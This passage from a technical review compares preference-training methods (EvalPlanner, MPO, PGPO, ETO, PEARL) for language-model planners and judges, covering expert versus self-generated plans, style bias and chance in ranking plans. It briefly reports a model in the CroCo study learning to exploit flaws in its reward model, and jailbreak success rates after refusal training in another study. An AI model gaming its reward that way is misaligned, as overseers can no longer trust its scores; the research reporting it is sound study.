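MPO and AdaPlan-H label only the plan's text. EvalPlanner, introduced by Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, labels the plan and its execution as one text. It trains a model to judge which of two answers to a question is better. The model first writes an evaluation plan from the question alone, then carries out the plan on both answers and gives a verdict.

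In one of their examples, a user asks for only the name and type of a restaurant described in a short text. The plan is to check that each answer gives both attributes and nothing else, and that the values match the text. The model follows the plan, finds that one answer adds a location and a price range, and picks the other.

The outcome is whether the verdict was right, so the better answer to each question must already be known. Saha and colleagues made such questions artificially. For ordinary chat requests, they altered the request and used the answer to the altered version as the worse answer to the original. For mathematics problems, they used solutions with wrong final results as the worse answers.

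For each question, the model samples five plans and executes each one eight times, four times with the answers in each of the two orders. Within each plan and order, every execution with a right verdict is paired with every execution with a wrong one. Four executions therefore give three pairs if three are right, and none if all are right or all are wrong.

By this definition, the chosen and rejected texts share the same plan. Writing $z$ for the plan, $e^c$ for the execution with the right verdict and $e^r$ for the one with the wrong verdict, the gap in the DPO loss becomes

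$$\log\rho(z,e^c)-\log\rho(z,e^r)=\log\rho(e^c\mid z)-\log\rho(e^r\mid z).$$

The plan cancels, as the coarse plan did above, so under the formula the pairs directly teach the model only how to carry out a plan. Saha and colleagues say the pairs also teach it to write better plans, but any such effect comes through the parameters that planning and execution share. EvalPlanner also leaves the strongest evidence about plans unused. If one plan leads to eight right verdicts and another to eight wrong ones, EvalPlanner makes no pair from either, whereas MPO would pair the two.

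Plans receive some direct training in the supervised stage, which uses one randomly drawn correct example per question. A plan with eight correct verdicts is four times as likely to supply that example as a plan with two.

Llama-3.1-70B nonetheless became a much better judge with this method, rising from 84.0% to 93.9% on RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two answers. A smaller experiment with 2,500 mathematics problems measured the training stages separately. The model reached 86.2% when trained to give verdicts without reasoning, 86.8% after supervised training with plans and executions, and 90.5% after DPO was added. Most of the improvement therefore came from the preference pairs. Going from three plans per question to five, with four executions each, added 0.5 points, while going from four executions to eight added 1.2. The larger gain from extra executions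 fits the method, since its preference pairs contrast executions.

Cao and colleagues also label plan and trajectory together, but they compare the agent's attempts with those of an expert.

| | MPO | AdaPlan-H | EvalPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label covers | Plan | Plan | Plan, execution and verdict |
| What a pair contrasts | Best and worst of five plans | Levels of detail, or two plans of equal detail | Right and wrong executions of one plan |
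| What drops out | The middle three plans, and tasks where all plans tie | Sampled plans without the most common number of levels | Questions with no right verdict, and plans whose executions all agree |
| Attempts per task | 25 | $17K$ | 40 |

If $K$ is five, as in MPO, AdaPlan-H needs 85 runs per task, 75 of them to find the right level of detail. EvalPlanner's 40 attempts take fewer resources than the same number of runs in an environment, because each attempt consists only of generated text. Environments with more randomness require more runs. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of ten plans from 50 random starting points in a crafting game, for a total of 500 runs per instruction.

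### What best-against-worst pairing gains and loses

Pairing the best plan with the worst gives the widest gap in measured reward within the sample. A wide gap is less likely than a narrow one to be due to chance, although chance can still have a large effect with only five runs per plan. This pairing also makes the chosen plan as good as the sample allows, and experiments on chat answers suggest that the quality of the chosen answer matters most.

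Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. They scored each trained model by how often an AI judge preferred its answers to a reference model's, corrected for length. When the rejected answers were always the worst ones, raising the chosen answers from low to best quality increased this win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answers were always the best ones, replacing the worst rejected answers with fairly good ones lowered it only from 36.5% to 33.6%.

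If plans behave like chat answers, MPO can do no better than the best of its five sampled plans. Pan and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that DPO gives no signal to raise the probability of a good output that never appears in the comparisons. If none of the five plans for the apple task mentions the fridge, ranking them won't teach the planner to mention it. Sampling more plans would help, but each extra plan requires five more runs.

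More samples also make the worst one more extreme, which can hurt training. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the number of chat answers per question from 5 to 200. Models trained on pairs of the best and worst answers stopped improving and in some cases got worse. The remedy was to keep the best answer as the chosen one but reject an answer about two standard deviations below the mean instead of the worst one. When few samples are available, they recommend rejecting the worst of five random answers, which is MPO's rule. A developer who samples 50 plans per task would have more reason to change that rule.

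The rule discards much of the data. In the apple example, 15 of the 25 runs only showed that plans B, C and E were neither best nor worst. Using every pair with unequal means would give nine pairs from the same runs, but in five of them the means would differ by only 0.2, or one success. Xiao and colleagues found that pairs with small gaps trained models poorly. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a compromise that pairs the best and worst answers only if their scores differ by at least a set amount. MPO has no such minimum and keeps every pair that is not a tie.

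Weak preferences can have large effects when they recur across many tasks. Pan and colleagues show that, if chosen and rejected outputs are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a planner writes two styles of plan equally often, and one style makes up 60% of chosen plans and 40% of rejected ones. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises that style's ratio of 1.5 to the tenth power, which multiplies its weight by about 58 and divides the other style's weight by the same factor. At the minimum of the loss, the planner would write the favoured style more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops well before this point but moves in the same direction, so a style that does only modestly better with one executor can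 come to dominate the planner's output. Wording that appears equally often in chosen and rejected plans has a ratio of 1, so its effects tend to cancel over many pairs.

### Pairs or scores

GRPO can use the mean rewards without forming pairs. The five plans for the apple task have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.204, so plan A scores 1.37, B and C score 0.39, E scores −0.59 and D scores −1.57. Plans B, C and E now contribute to training too. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) trains a planner with GRPO in this way while its executors stay frozen.

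But GRPO does not preserve the absolute size of a lead either. If one plan averages 0.6 and the other four average 0.4, the better plan scores 2.0, even though it had only one more success than each of the others. That is higher than plan A's score with its 0.8 average, because this group's standard deviation is small. When all plans tie, every score is 0 and the task provides no training signal, just as in MPO.

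In practice, when the samples are drawn from the model matters more than whether training uses pairs or scores. MPO works offline, sampling all its plans before preference training begins. Online methods sample from the current model throughout training, so the comparisons reflect what the model now writes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with both kinds of method. Offline DPO raised accuracy on one test from 47.4% to 53.7%. Online DPO, which uses pairs, and GRPO, which uses scores, both reached between 58% and 59%, as did a version of DPO that refreshed the sampling model only once every 100 training steps.

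A comparison with EvalPlanner is closer to planning. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on the same questions and answers as EvalPlanner, but used online GRPO instead of two rounds of DPO. On PPE, a benchmark for judges, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 59.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67.9% to 69.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, the larger model's accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8% to 93.3%. Whitehouse and colleagues also changed the prompt and how training handles the order of the answers, so GRPO may not account for all of the improvement. Their standard prompt asked the model to think but didn't require a plan, and a prompt that required one worked about equally well.

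Online training is not always better than offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of chat models in several languages, online DPO did worse than offline DPO because the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model that scored its answers. An environment that checks the final state of a task has no learned reward model to exploit, but its checks can still have gaps.

The main obstacle to training a planner online is that each new batch of plans has to be run before training can continue. Offline pairs need one large batch of runs, which a developer can spread over many machines and reuse in later experiments. Training in rounds lies between the two. EvalPlanner scored 92.5% on RewardBench after a single round of DPO on all its data, and 93.9% when it trained on part of the data first and then sampled the rest from the improved model. Volovikova and colleagues also train in rounds,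 but they train the executor as well as the planner. They describe DPO in this role as a light bias towards plans that the executor can learn from early, "rather than a precise credit assignment mechanism".

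## Comparing expert plans with the agent's own plans

The comparisons so far were mostly between plans from the same planner. A developer can also compare the agent's own plan with an expert plan, which a person or a stronger model wrote or summarised from a successful demonstration. This requires fewer new attempts at the task, because the expert's result is already recorded and only the agent has to run. It can also teach the agent plans that it would rarely write itself. But the expert's reward usually depends on the expert's execution as well as the plan, so the difference in reward may have little to do with the plans.

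### Hindsight in expert plans

Even a strong model often plans badly for a website it has never seen. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), the model derives a plan from a finished trajectory. The plan fits the website because an agent has already taken those steps there.

The agent samples its own plan from $\pi(p\mid u)$, which depends only on the task instruction $u$. The expert plan is sampled from $g(p\mid u,\tau)$, where $g$ is the summarising model and $\tau$ is a successful trajectory, so it can include information the agent doesn't have when it plans. If the demonstration found the apple in cabinet 9, for example, the expert plan can send the executor straight there. Fine-tuning on many such plans teaches a planner to name specific places without any basis for choosing them.

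Developers try to keep this hindsight out. Xiong and colleagues corrected plans that were too specific to one room. In PGPO, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the expert's thoughts without the observations, and told it to leave out anything from the observations. Some information from the observations can still reach the plans, because each thought depends on the observation before it. One PGPO plan for the apple task lists only the fridge and the cabinets as places to search, out of 24 places in the kitchen. That choice could come from common sense or from where the expert went in a demonstration.

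*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has a more direct safeguard. Its prompt asks a model to divide a recorded trajectory into subgoals that are "justified at their initial observation", meaning that each subgoal must make sense given what the agent could see when it started on that subgoal. But the model still reads the whole trajectory, and Baron and Hershey's experiments with students showed that a known outcome is hard to ignore.

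### Expert successes against the agent's failures

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, introduced a method called ETO that pairs expert trajectories with the agent's failures. Their agent writes a thought before each action but no separate plan, so each pair contrasts two whole trajectories. Training has four stages:

1. Fine-tune the agent on expert trajectories.
2. Have it attempt each training task once.
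3. Compare its reward with the expert's, label the trajectory with the higher reward "chosen", and discard ties.
4. Train on the pairs with DPO, then repeat from stage 2 with the improved agent.

With Llama-2-7B, ETO raised the average reward over supervised fine-tuning from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop and from 53.0 to 65.0 on ScienceWorld's unfamiliar tasks. But scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld declined after the third round of training, and in ALFWorld the second and third rounds left the agent worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Song and colleagues suggest that the agent overfits because every round uses the same expert trajectories and tasks.

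The expert also has an advantage in these comparisons because developers choose demonstrations that got good results. For WebShop, Song and colleagues added GPT-4's attempts to a few human demonstrations, but only those attempts with a reward above 0.7. GPT-4's average reward on the test tasks was 0.63. The comparison used the agent's single attempt whatever its reward.

This selection can create a preference for the expert even when the agent is equally good. Suppose that each succeeds in 70% of attempts at tasks with a reward of 0 or 1, and that the developer discards the expert's failures. The agent then ties in 70% of comparisons, loses in 30% and never wins. Once ties are dropped, every pair in the training data favours the expert.

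### How PGPO works

PGPO (planning guided preference optimisation) adds an explicit plan to this scheme. The plan is written in pseudocode, which looks like a computer program but does not have to run. Each step has a number and a function-like name, and may also have parameters, a returned value, and control words such as "if" and "for". The first step of the apple plan is `object_name, location = locate_object(candidate_locations)`. A separate list specifies "apple" as the object and the fridge and cabinets as the candidate locations. The same steps can be reused for another heating task by changing the list.

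GPT-4o wrote one plan for each expert trajectory, and three researchers checked the plans and corrected about 15% of them. Cao and colleagues put each plan into the first thought of its trajectory and fine-tuned four models on these trajectories. In 10 of 12 comparisons, agents trained with pseudocode plans scored higher than agents trained with plain English plans or no plans.

The gain from this stage doesn't seem to depend on having a stronger model write the plans. When Mistral-7B wrote its own pseudocode plans for the training data, the fine-tuned agent scored 75.0 in ALFWorld's familiar rooms and 72.4 in unfamiliar ones, the same as with GPT-4o's plans. The actions in the training data still came from the expert.

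Preference training then uses two rewards.

The **plan-driven reward** is the outcome reward of a whole attempt. The agent writes a plan and carries it out, and its reward is compared with that of the expert's plan and trajectory. The attempt with the higher reward becomes the chosen one.

The **plan-following reward** is meant to measure how well the agent acts on a good plan. The agent receives the expert's plan and the expert's first action, and continues from there. To score its next step, a copy of the agent finishes the task five times from that point, and the average outcome reward is the score:

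$$r_f=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r_i .$$

The expert's second step gets a score the same way. The pair consists of the two full continuations, although the scores measure only how promising the second step was.

The training loss has three parts with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_p+\mathcal{L}_f+\mathcal{L}_s .$$

$\mathcal{L}_p$ is the DPO loss on the plan-driven pairs, $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the DPO loss on the plan-following pairs, and $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the supervised loss on the chosen plan and trajectory. After each round, the improved agent attempts the tasks again, for up to four rounds.

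Only $\mathcal{L}_p$ contrasts two plans. With $\rho$ as before for the new model's probability divided by the reference model's, the gap inside this loss splits into two parts:

$$\big[\log\rho(p_w)-\log\rho(p_l)\big]+\big[\log\rho(\tau_w\mid p_w)-\log\rho(\tau_l\mid p_l)\big].$$

The first bracket concerns the plans and the second their execution. A single label covers both, so if the expert won through better execution, training still makes the expert's plan more likely. In $\mathcal{L}_f$, both sides of the comparison have the expert's plan in context, so that loss doesn't compare plans. PGPO therefore never compares two plans carried out by the same executor.

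### Results of PGPO

Cao and colleagues compared PGPO with supervised fine-tuning, ETO and IPR, a method from *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024). IPR also trains on expert trajectories, but it compares the agent's actions with the expert's at each step. The scores below are averages over ALFWorld's familiar and unfamiliar rooms, WebShop, and TextCraft, a game about crafting Minecraft items.

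| Model | Supervised | ETO | IPR | PGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.9 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 56.6 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.2 | 61.9 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.4 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 66.7 |

PGPO had the highest average with every model. Its lead was largest on TextCraft, where it completed six to eight more of the 100 test tasks than the better of ETO and IPR. On WebShop with Mistral-7B, IPR scored slightly higher.

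These scores are somewhat too high for every method except supervised fine-tuning, because Cao and colleagues report the best result from any round. If four rounds each had a true success rate of 75% on a test set of 140 tasks, the size of ALFWorld's familiar set, and their errors were independent, the best score would be nearly four points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, since different rounds tend to fail on the same tasks. The bias affects ETO, IPR and PGPO alike, so it matters more for their lead over supervised fine-tuning than for the differences among them.

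PGPO's lead over ETO also depends on which ETO results one uses. On ScienceWorld's unfamiliar tasks with Llama-2-7B, Cao and colleagues report 66.2 for PGPO and 56.8 for their own run of ETO, a lead of 9.4 points. Song and colleagues had reported 65.0 for ETO with the same model, which would reduce the lead to 1.2 points. The supervised agents in the two papers scored almost the same, at 52.4 and 53.0, so a difference in starting point does not explain the gap between the two ETO scores.

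To see which parts of PGPO matter, Cao and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time with Llama-2-7B:

| Version | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGPO | 76.4 | 76.9 | 72.2 | 43.0 |
| English plans instead of pseudocode | 75.7 | 71.6 | 69.6 | 40.0 |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_f$ | 74.3 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 41.0 |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_s$ | 69.3 | 68.7 | 64.8 | 35.0 |

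The supervised loss matters most, and without it the average falls to 59.5, slightly below ETO's 60.9. A good part of PGPO's advantage therefore depends on continuing to imitate the chosen attempts, many of which are the expert's. Pseudocode helps most in unfamiliar rooms, and the plan-following pairs add about two points on average.

No version leaves out $\mathcal{L}_p$, the only loss that contrasts the expert's plan with the agent's. The experiments therefore show that the full method works, but not how much this comparison contributes.

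### When the executor changes along with the plan

The comparison behind $\mathcal{L}_p$ breaks the first premise, that the executor tried both plans under the same conditions. An invented example shows what can go wrong. The expert's plan for the apple task is short: "find the apple, heat it, serve it". The agent's own plan is clumsier, but it includes a reminder to open closed containers, which the agent tends to forget. The average rewards are:

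| | Expert carries it out | Agent carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's plan | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Agent's plan | 0.9 | 0.4 |

ETO and PGPO compare the expert's own attempt, at 1.0, with the agent's own attempt, at 0.4. The expert's attempt wins easily, so the expert's plan becomes the chosen plan. But the agent does slightly worse with that plan than with its own. With $Q_E$ for plan value when the expert acts, $Q_A$ for plan value when the agent acts, and $p_E$ and $p_A$ for their plans, the difference is

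$$Q_E(p_E)-Q_A(p_A)=\underbrace{Q_E(p_E)-Q_A(p_E)}_{\text{execution: }0.65}+\underbrace{Q_A(p_E)-Q_A(p_A)}_{\text{plan: }-0.05}=0.6 .$$

The effect of execution hides the small negative effect of the plan.

How much this matters depends on what the developer trains. If the executor stays frozen and only the planner learns from the label, the agent's reward falls from 0.4 to 0.35. In ETO and PGPO, the same model also learns from the expert's actions. The label is correct for the attempt as a whole, and the agent may well improve. It might learn to open containers without a reminder, and the shorter plan would then work just as well. But that improvement wouldn't show that the expert's plans were better for the agent from the start.

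In a fairer test, one executor would carry out both plans, equally often and from the same starting state. PGPO would need few changes to do this, since it already runs the agent five times from a point after the expert's plan. Five complete runs with each plan would take ten runs per task. Meta Plan Optimization avoids an unfair comparison by having one frozen executor run every plan.

Hindsight still gives a plan an advantage when the same executor runs both plans. For example, a plan that names cabinet 9 because the apple was found there will also win this comparison, unless the apple moves between runs.

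The plan-following comparison can also become unfair over time. Cao and colleagues' algorithm takes the expert's score from runs before the first round of preference training but recalculates the agent's score in every round. If the copy that finishes the task improves along with the agent, the agent's scores in later rounds come from a better finisher than the expert's score did. Rescoring the expert's step in each round would prevent this.

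### Learning quality or learning style

Expert plans differ from an agent's own plans in length, vocabulary, layout and other ways unrelated to quality. As Pan and colleagues' formula showed, DPO training favours any feature that is more common in chosen texts than in rejected ones, whether or not it makes a plan better. If the expert's plan is always the chosen one, the expert's writing habits appear only in the chosen texts, and the agent can lower its loss by copying the expert's style.

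Experiments on chat models show that this happens. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) paired answers from Gemma-2-9B and the weaker Mistral-7B to 60,000 requests, then labelled the same pairs in two ways. In one dataset, a reward model chose the better answer in each pair, and about 70% of the chosen answers came from Gemma. In the other, they always labelled Gemma's answer as the chosen one.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B on each dataset and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's, correcting for length. The model's win rate was 14.2% before this training. Training with a separate judgement for each pair raised it to 20.0%, while always preferring Gemma lowered it to 10.3%. Two models were trained and evaluated on four measures each, and always preferring Gemma gave worse results than no training in six of the eight comparisons. The trained models also reproduced superficial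 features, such as Gemma's use of emojis.

Pairs from a single source did better still. The win rate rose to 22.8% when both answers came from Llama-3.2-1B itself, and to 24.6% when both came from Gemma. Using the same model for both answers helped because fewer irrelevant differences separated them, and the Gemma result shows that outside text was not harmful in itself. Huang and Goyal recommend choosing pairs with a large difference in reward and a small difference in wording.

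ETO and PGPO label each pair by reward, which resembles the better of the two labelling methods. But in ALFWorld the reward is 0 or 1, so an agent can at best tie with a successful demonstration. Every plan-driven pair built on such a demonstration therefore favours the expert, just as every pair in the worse dataset favoured Gemma. WebShop's rewards are graded, so the agent can sometimes score higher than the expert.

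In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such training to teach six models to refuse harmful requests, with GPT-4o's answers as chosen and each model's own answers as rejected. The DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. A simple classifier could also tell the two sets of answers apart almost perfectly, so the models could easily lower the loss without learning anything about safety. After training, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 30% to 66% of the time, compared with 1% to 29% when both answers came from the model itself and a reward model chose between them. Matching the answers for length, cleaning up their formatting or equalising their relevance made little difference, so editing the texts does not easily fix the problem.

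On general knowledge and reasoning tests, however, the source of the pairs hardly mattered. Planning might resemble either case. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) suggests that a model's own samples help most on tasks with objectively right answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference in open-ended writing. Agent tasks with a checkable final state are closer to mathematics, so the agent's own plans are probably the better choice for them.

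A weak model may still need outside data. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a Mistral model without instruction training learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B than from its own. Two models that already had instruction training learned more from their own samples. None of these studies trained planners. However, a developer can check for the same problem before training a planner by testing whether a simple classifier can recognise the expert's plans from their wording alone.

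Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues found that the PGPO agent performed best in the round in which its own attempts beat the expert's most often. When the agent wins more pairs, its style appears more often on the chosen side, so wording becomes a less reliable clue to the label. Another, simpler explanation is that a better agent wins more often on training tasks and also scores higher on test tasks. Either way, developers could choose the final round by counting these wins on the training tasks, without looking at test scores.

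### Training an executor on expert plans

The source of the plans also matters when developers train the executor. In a crafting game, Volovikova and colleagues trained one agent on human-written plans and others on plans from a language model that learned from the agents' results. To succeed, an agent had to achieve all the goals in the instruction and no others.

On training instructions that combined several goals, the agent with human plans succeeded in 43% of attempts and the agent with self-generated plans in 21%. On new combinations of familiar goals, success fell to about 22% with human plans and to between 12% and 17% with self-generated plans. The agent trained on human plans still succeeded more often, but it lost about half of its success rate, while the other agent lost between a fifth and two fifths.

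Volovikova and colleagues conclude that self-generated plans lead to better generalisation, and they attribute this to the plans' variety. The agent with human plans saw one plan per instruction, while the other saw up to 20, so the experiment changed both the number of plans and their source. Twenty human plans per instruction might have worked as well or better. The agent with self-generated plans also started from a much lower score, which left less room for its score to fall.

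Another experiment weakly supports the role of variety. Keeping only the most successful plans, without updating the planner, raised success on training instructions from 30% to 34% but barely changed it on new combinations, from 11% to 10%.

### Rewarding a match with the expert plan

A developer can also use an expert plan as an answer key. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a planner for questions that require several tools in sequence, such as one lookup whose result feeds into the next. The planner's reward is the share of steps in the reference plan for which it chose the right tool at the right position. If the reference plan has $m$ steps with tools $t_1^*,\dots,t_m^*$, and the planner's own plan has $n$ steps with tools $t_1,\dots,t_n$, then

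$$R(p)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,m)}\mathbf{1}[t_i=t_i^*],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the tools match and 0 otherwise. No executor takes part in this calculation, so differences in execution cannot distort it. The planner also gets partial credit for a plan that is only half right.

On the ToolHop benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter planner trained with this reward reached a success rate of 56.5%. When rewarded only for final task success, it reached 23.4%, below the 46.2% of a model with supervised fine-tuning. The plans also raised the success rates of other executors, from 49.0% to 55.5% for GPT-4o and from 45.5% to 51.0% for Qwen2.5-72B.

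This reward works only if there is one right plan. Suppose the reference plan uses four different tools, and the planner inserts a harmless extra lookup at the start. Each of the four tools then comes one position late, so the reward drops from 1 to 0, although the plan would still work. If the planner instead adds three useless steps at the end, the reward stays at 1.

ToolHop suits the method unusually well. It has 3,912 tools for 995 questions, or 3.93 per question, and the average solution has 3.93 steps. Each question apparently comes with little more than the tools it needs, so the method has few alternative plans to penalise. By contrast, in a kitchen with 24 places to search, many different plans are equally good.

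*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) gives a sense of how far a match with human plans can diverge from success. The study used 104 tasks on live websites for which experts had marked the essential intermediate steps. gpt-5-nano wrote plans for them in either plain English or PDDL, a formal planning language that states each step's conditions and effects, and then judged how well its steps matched the experts' steps. The English plans fully matched 60.6% of the experts' steps and the PDDL plans 67.7%.

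The model had divided most of the other human steps into smaller ones, and its English plans averaged 5.5 steps, compared with 3.0 in the human plans. In about 70% of the cases where the model divided a step, the executor could not do the original step but could do the smaller ones. A reward for matching the human plan would discourage such divisions.

The human plans did better than the English ones overall, and slightly better than the PDDL ones. The agent still completed only 36.4% of tasks with the human plans. Most of its errors were in execution, such as following links that did not exist or repeating actions that had no effect. Pairing the human plan with the agent's own would do little to fix these errors.

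Aghzal and colleagues also let the agent revise its plan once after a failed attempt. The revised plans matched the human ones less closely, with full matches falling from 60.6% to 56.1% for English and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL. Yet the agent completed more of the steps in the revised plans and more of the tasks. The revised plans drew on what the agent had seen on the site and only needed to cover what was left to do, so some difference from a plan for the whole task is expected. Still, the result shows that plans can become more useful to an agent while matching human plans less closely.

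### When the expert plan is the better signal

An agent learns nothing about a task from comparing its own plans if every run fails, because all the plans tie. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of runs, whatever plan it follows. In the 25 runs that Meta Plan Optimization uses per task, the probability of at least one success is $1-0.99^{25}$, or about 22%. More than three quarters of such tasks would provide no pair, and the rest would mostly provide pairs that reflect a single lucky run.

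Expert data can help an agent that can't yet complete any tasks on its own. Llama-2-7B completed none of the ALFWorld test tasks without agent training, but after supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories it completed 60% of those in familiar rooms.

Song and colleagues tested training without expert trajectories on WebShop, where the untrained model averaged 17.9 out of 100. Training it only on comparisons between its own repeated attempts at the tasks lowered the average to 12.5. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the better attempts, instead brought the average to 48.4, and adding comparisons after that raised it to 51.2. An agent first trained on expert trajectories averaged 63.1 before any comparisons. A weak agent seems to need good examples before it learns from comparisons, and an expert is the quickest source of them.

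Expert plans are also useful when they contain information the agent would not discover by sampling, for example that a shop lists its opening hours on a separate page. Once the agent sometimes succeeds, a developer can add the expert plan to the agent's own candidates and have the same executor run them all. The expert plan then becomes the chosen plan only on tasks where it earns this agent the highest average reward.

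## How chance affects the ranking of plans

Developers usually have only a few runs of each plan, so the plan with the highest average reward may not be the best, even when the same executor runs every plan from the same starting state.

### Where the variation comes from

One source of chance is the executor, which picks each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often the executor picks unlikely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Xiong and colleagues scored plans with the executor at a temperature of 0.7.

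A small early difference can change the whole run, because each token depends on the text before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the same agent to resolve a problem report for Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one attempt, the agent then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

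The environment can vary too. For example, the simulated customer in τ-bench may phrase its replies differently each time. The grader is a third source of noise, though a program that checks the final state usually adds none. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran the grading programs of 108 professional tasks five times on the same outputs and got identical verdicts. Language-model judges are less consistent, as Jia and colleagues found with their plan-quality judge.

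Sediqin and colleagues also had five agents repeat 50 of these tasks five times. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. In a larger set of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance in scores, and run-to-run variation accounted for the rest. But plans for the same task share its difficulty, so chance accounts for a larger part of the differences in their scores.

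Ranking plans may take more runs when the executor is weaker. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests agents that diagnose faults. An agent using the model Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of cases in three identical passes. With the stronger model Sol, it solved between 86.7% and 87.8% each time.

### How often the worse plan wins

Suppose one plan succeeds in 60% of runs and another in 40%. If a developer runs each once, the plans tie in 48% of comparisons, and the worse plan wins about 31% of the rest.

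The better plan's chance of success and the worse plan's chance of failure are both 0.6. If each plan is run $n$ times, the better plan's successes plus the worse plan's failures therefore follow a binomial distribution with $2n$ trials. The better plan ranks higher if this total exceeds $n$, and the plans tie if it equals $n$.

| Runs per plan | Tie | Better plan wins | Worse plan wins | Wrong, among comparisons with a winner | Standard error |
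|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 36% | 16% | 31% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 20% | 63% | 17% | 21% | 0.31 |
| 25 | 4% | 90% | 6% | 6% | 0.14 |

Going from one run to five hardly changes how often the worse plan wins. The extra runs mostly turn ties into correct results.

The last column is the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

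$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates. With five runs of each plan, the standard error is 0.31, which is larger than the true gap of 0.2. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. A developer would need about 94 runs of each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level.

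Errors are most common between plans of similar quality, where choosing the worse plan loses the least reward. With one run each, the worse plan wins about 40% of the comparisons that don't tie if the true success rates are 0.55 and 0.45, but only about 1% if they are 0.9 and 0.1.

### Picking the best and worst of five

Pairing the highest-scoring plan with the lowest-scoring one makes a difference in scores more likely to arise by chance. Suppose five plans all have a true success rate of 0.5 and each gets five runs. In 99.4% of such tasks, the plans don't all have the same number of successes, so there is a "best" and a "worst" plan. On average, the "best" plan scores 0.75 and the "worst" 0.25.

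Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even if no single estimate is biased. A plan can come first because it is good or because it was lucky, and selecting the winner favours both. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when a developer picks the best of $K$ candidates:

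$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Q_{\text{best}}-Q_{\text{best}}]=(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for $K = 5$. Suppose a planner's plans have true success rates with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. If five plans are run five times each, $\sigma$ is about 0.24 and $h^2$ about 0.17. The plan with the highest measured score then scores 0.78 on average, but its true success rate averages only 0.55.

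Repeated runs by Sediqin and colleagues show the same effect. Among tasks whose results varied between runs, those an agent had originally passed scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average when repeated, depending on the agent. Tasks it had originally failed tended to score higher when repeated, and the overall average barely changed.

The developer can remove this bias by using the first runs only to pick two plans, then running both again and labeling them from the new results alone. If the plans are equally good, the expected gap in the new runs is zero, and with five new runs each, the original winner comes out ahead again only 38% of the time. Keeping only the pairs where the same plan wins again would therefore discard most of these false preferences.

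Requiring a minimum gap in successes between two plans takes no extra runs, but it leaves many false preferences. In the example with five equal plans, a minimum gap of two successes out of five still leaves a false preference in 86% of tasks, and a minimum gap of three leaves one in half of them.

A developer can also weight each label by confidence. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, a plan that wins by three successes to two has a 72% chance of being better, and one that wins by five to none has a 99.9% chance. With $q$ for this probability and $\Delta$ for the gap inside the DPO loss, including the factor $\beta$, the weighted loss is

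$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Ordinary DPO sets $q=1$, so its loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The weighted loss is lowest at a finite gap, which is small when the evidence is weak.

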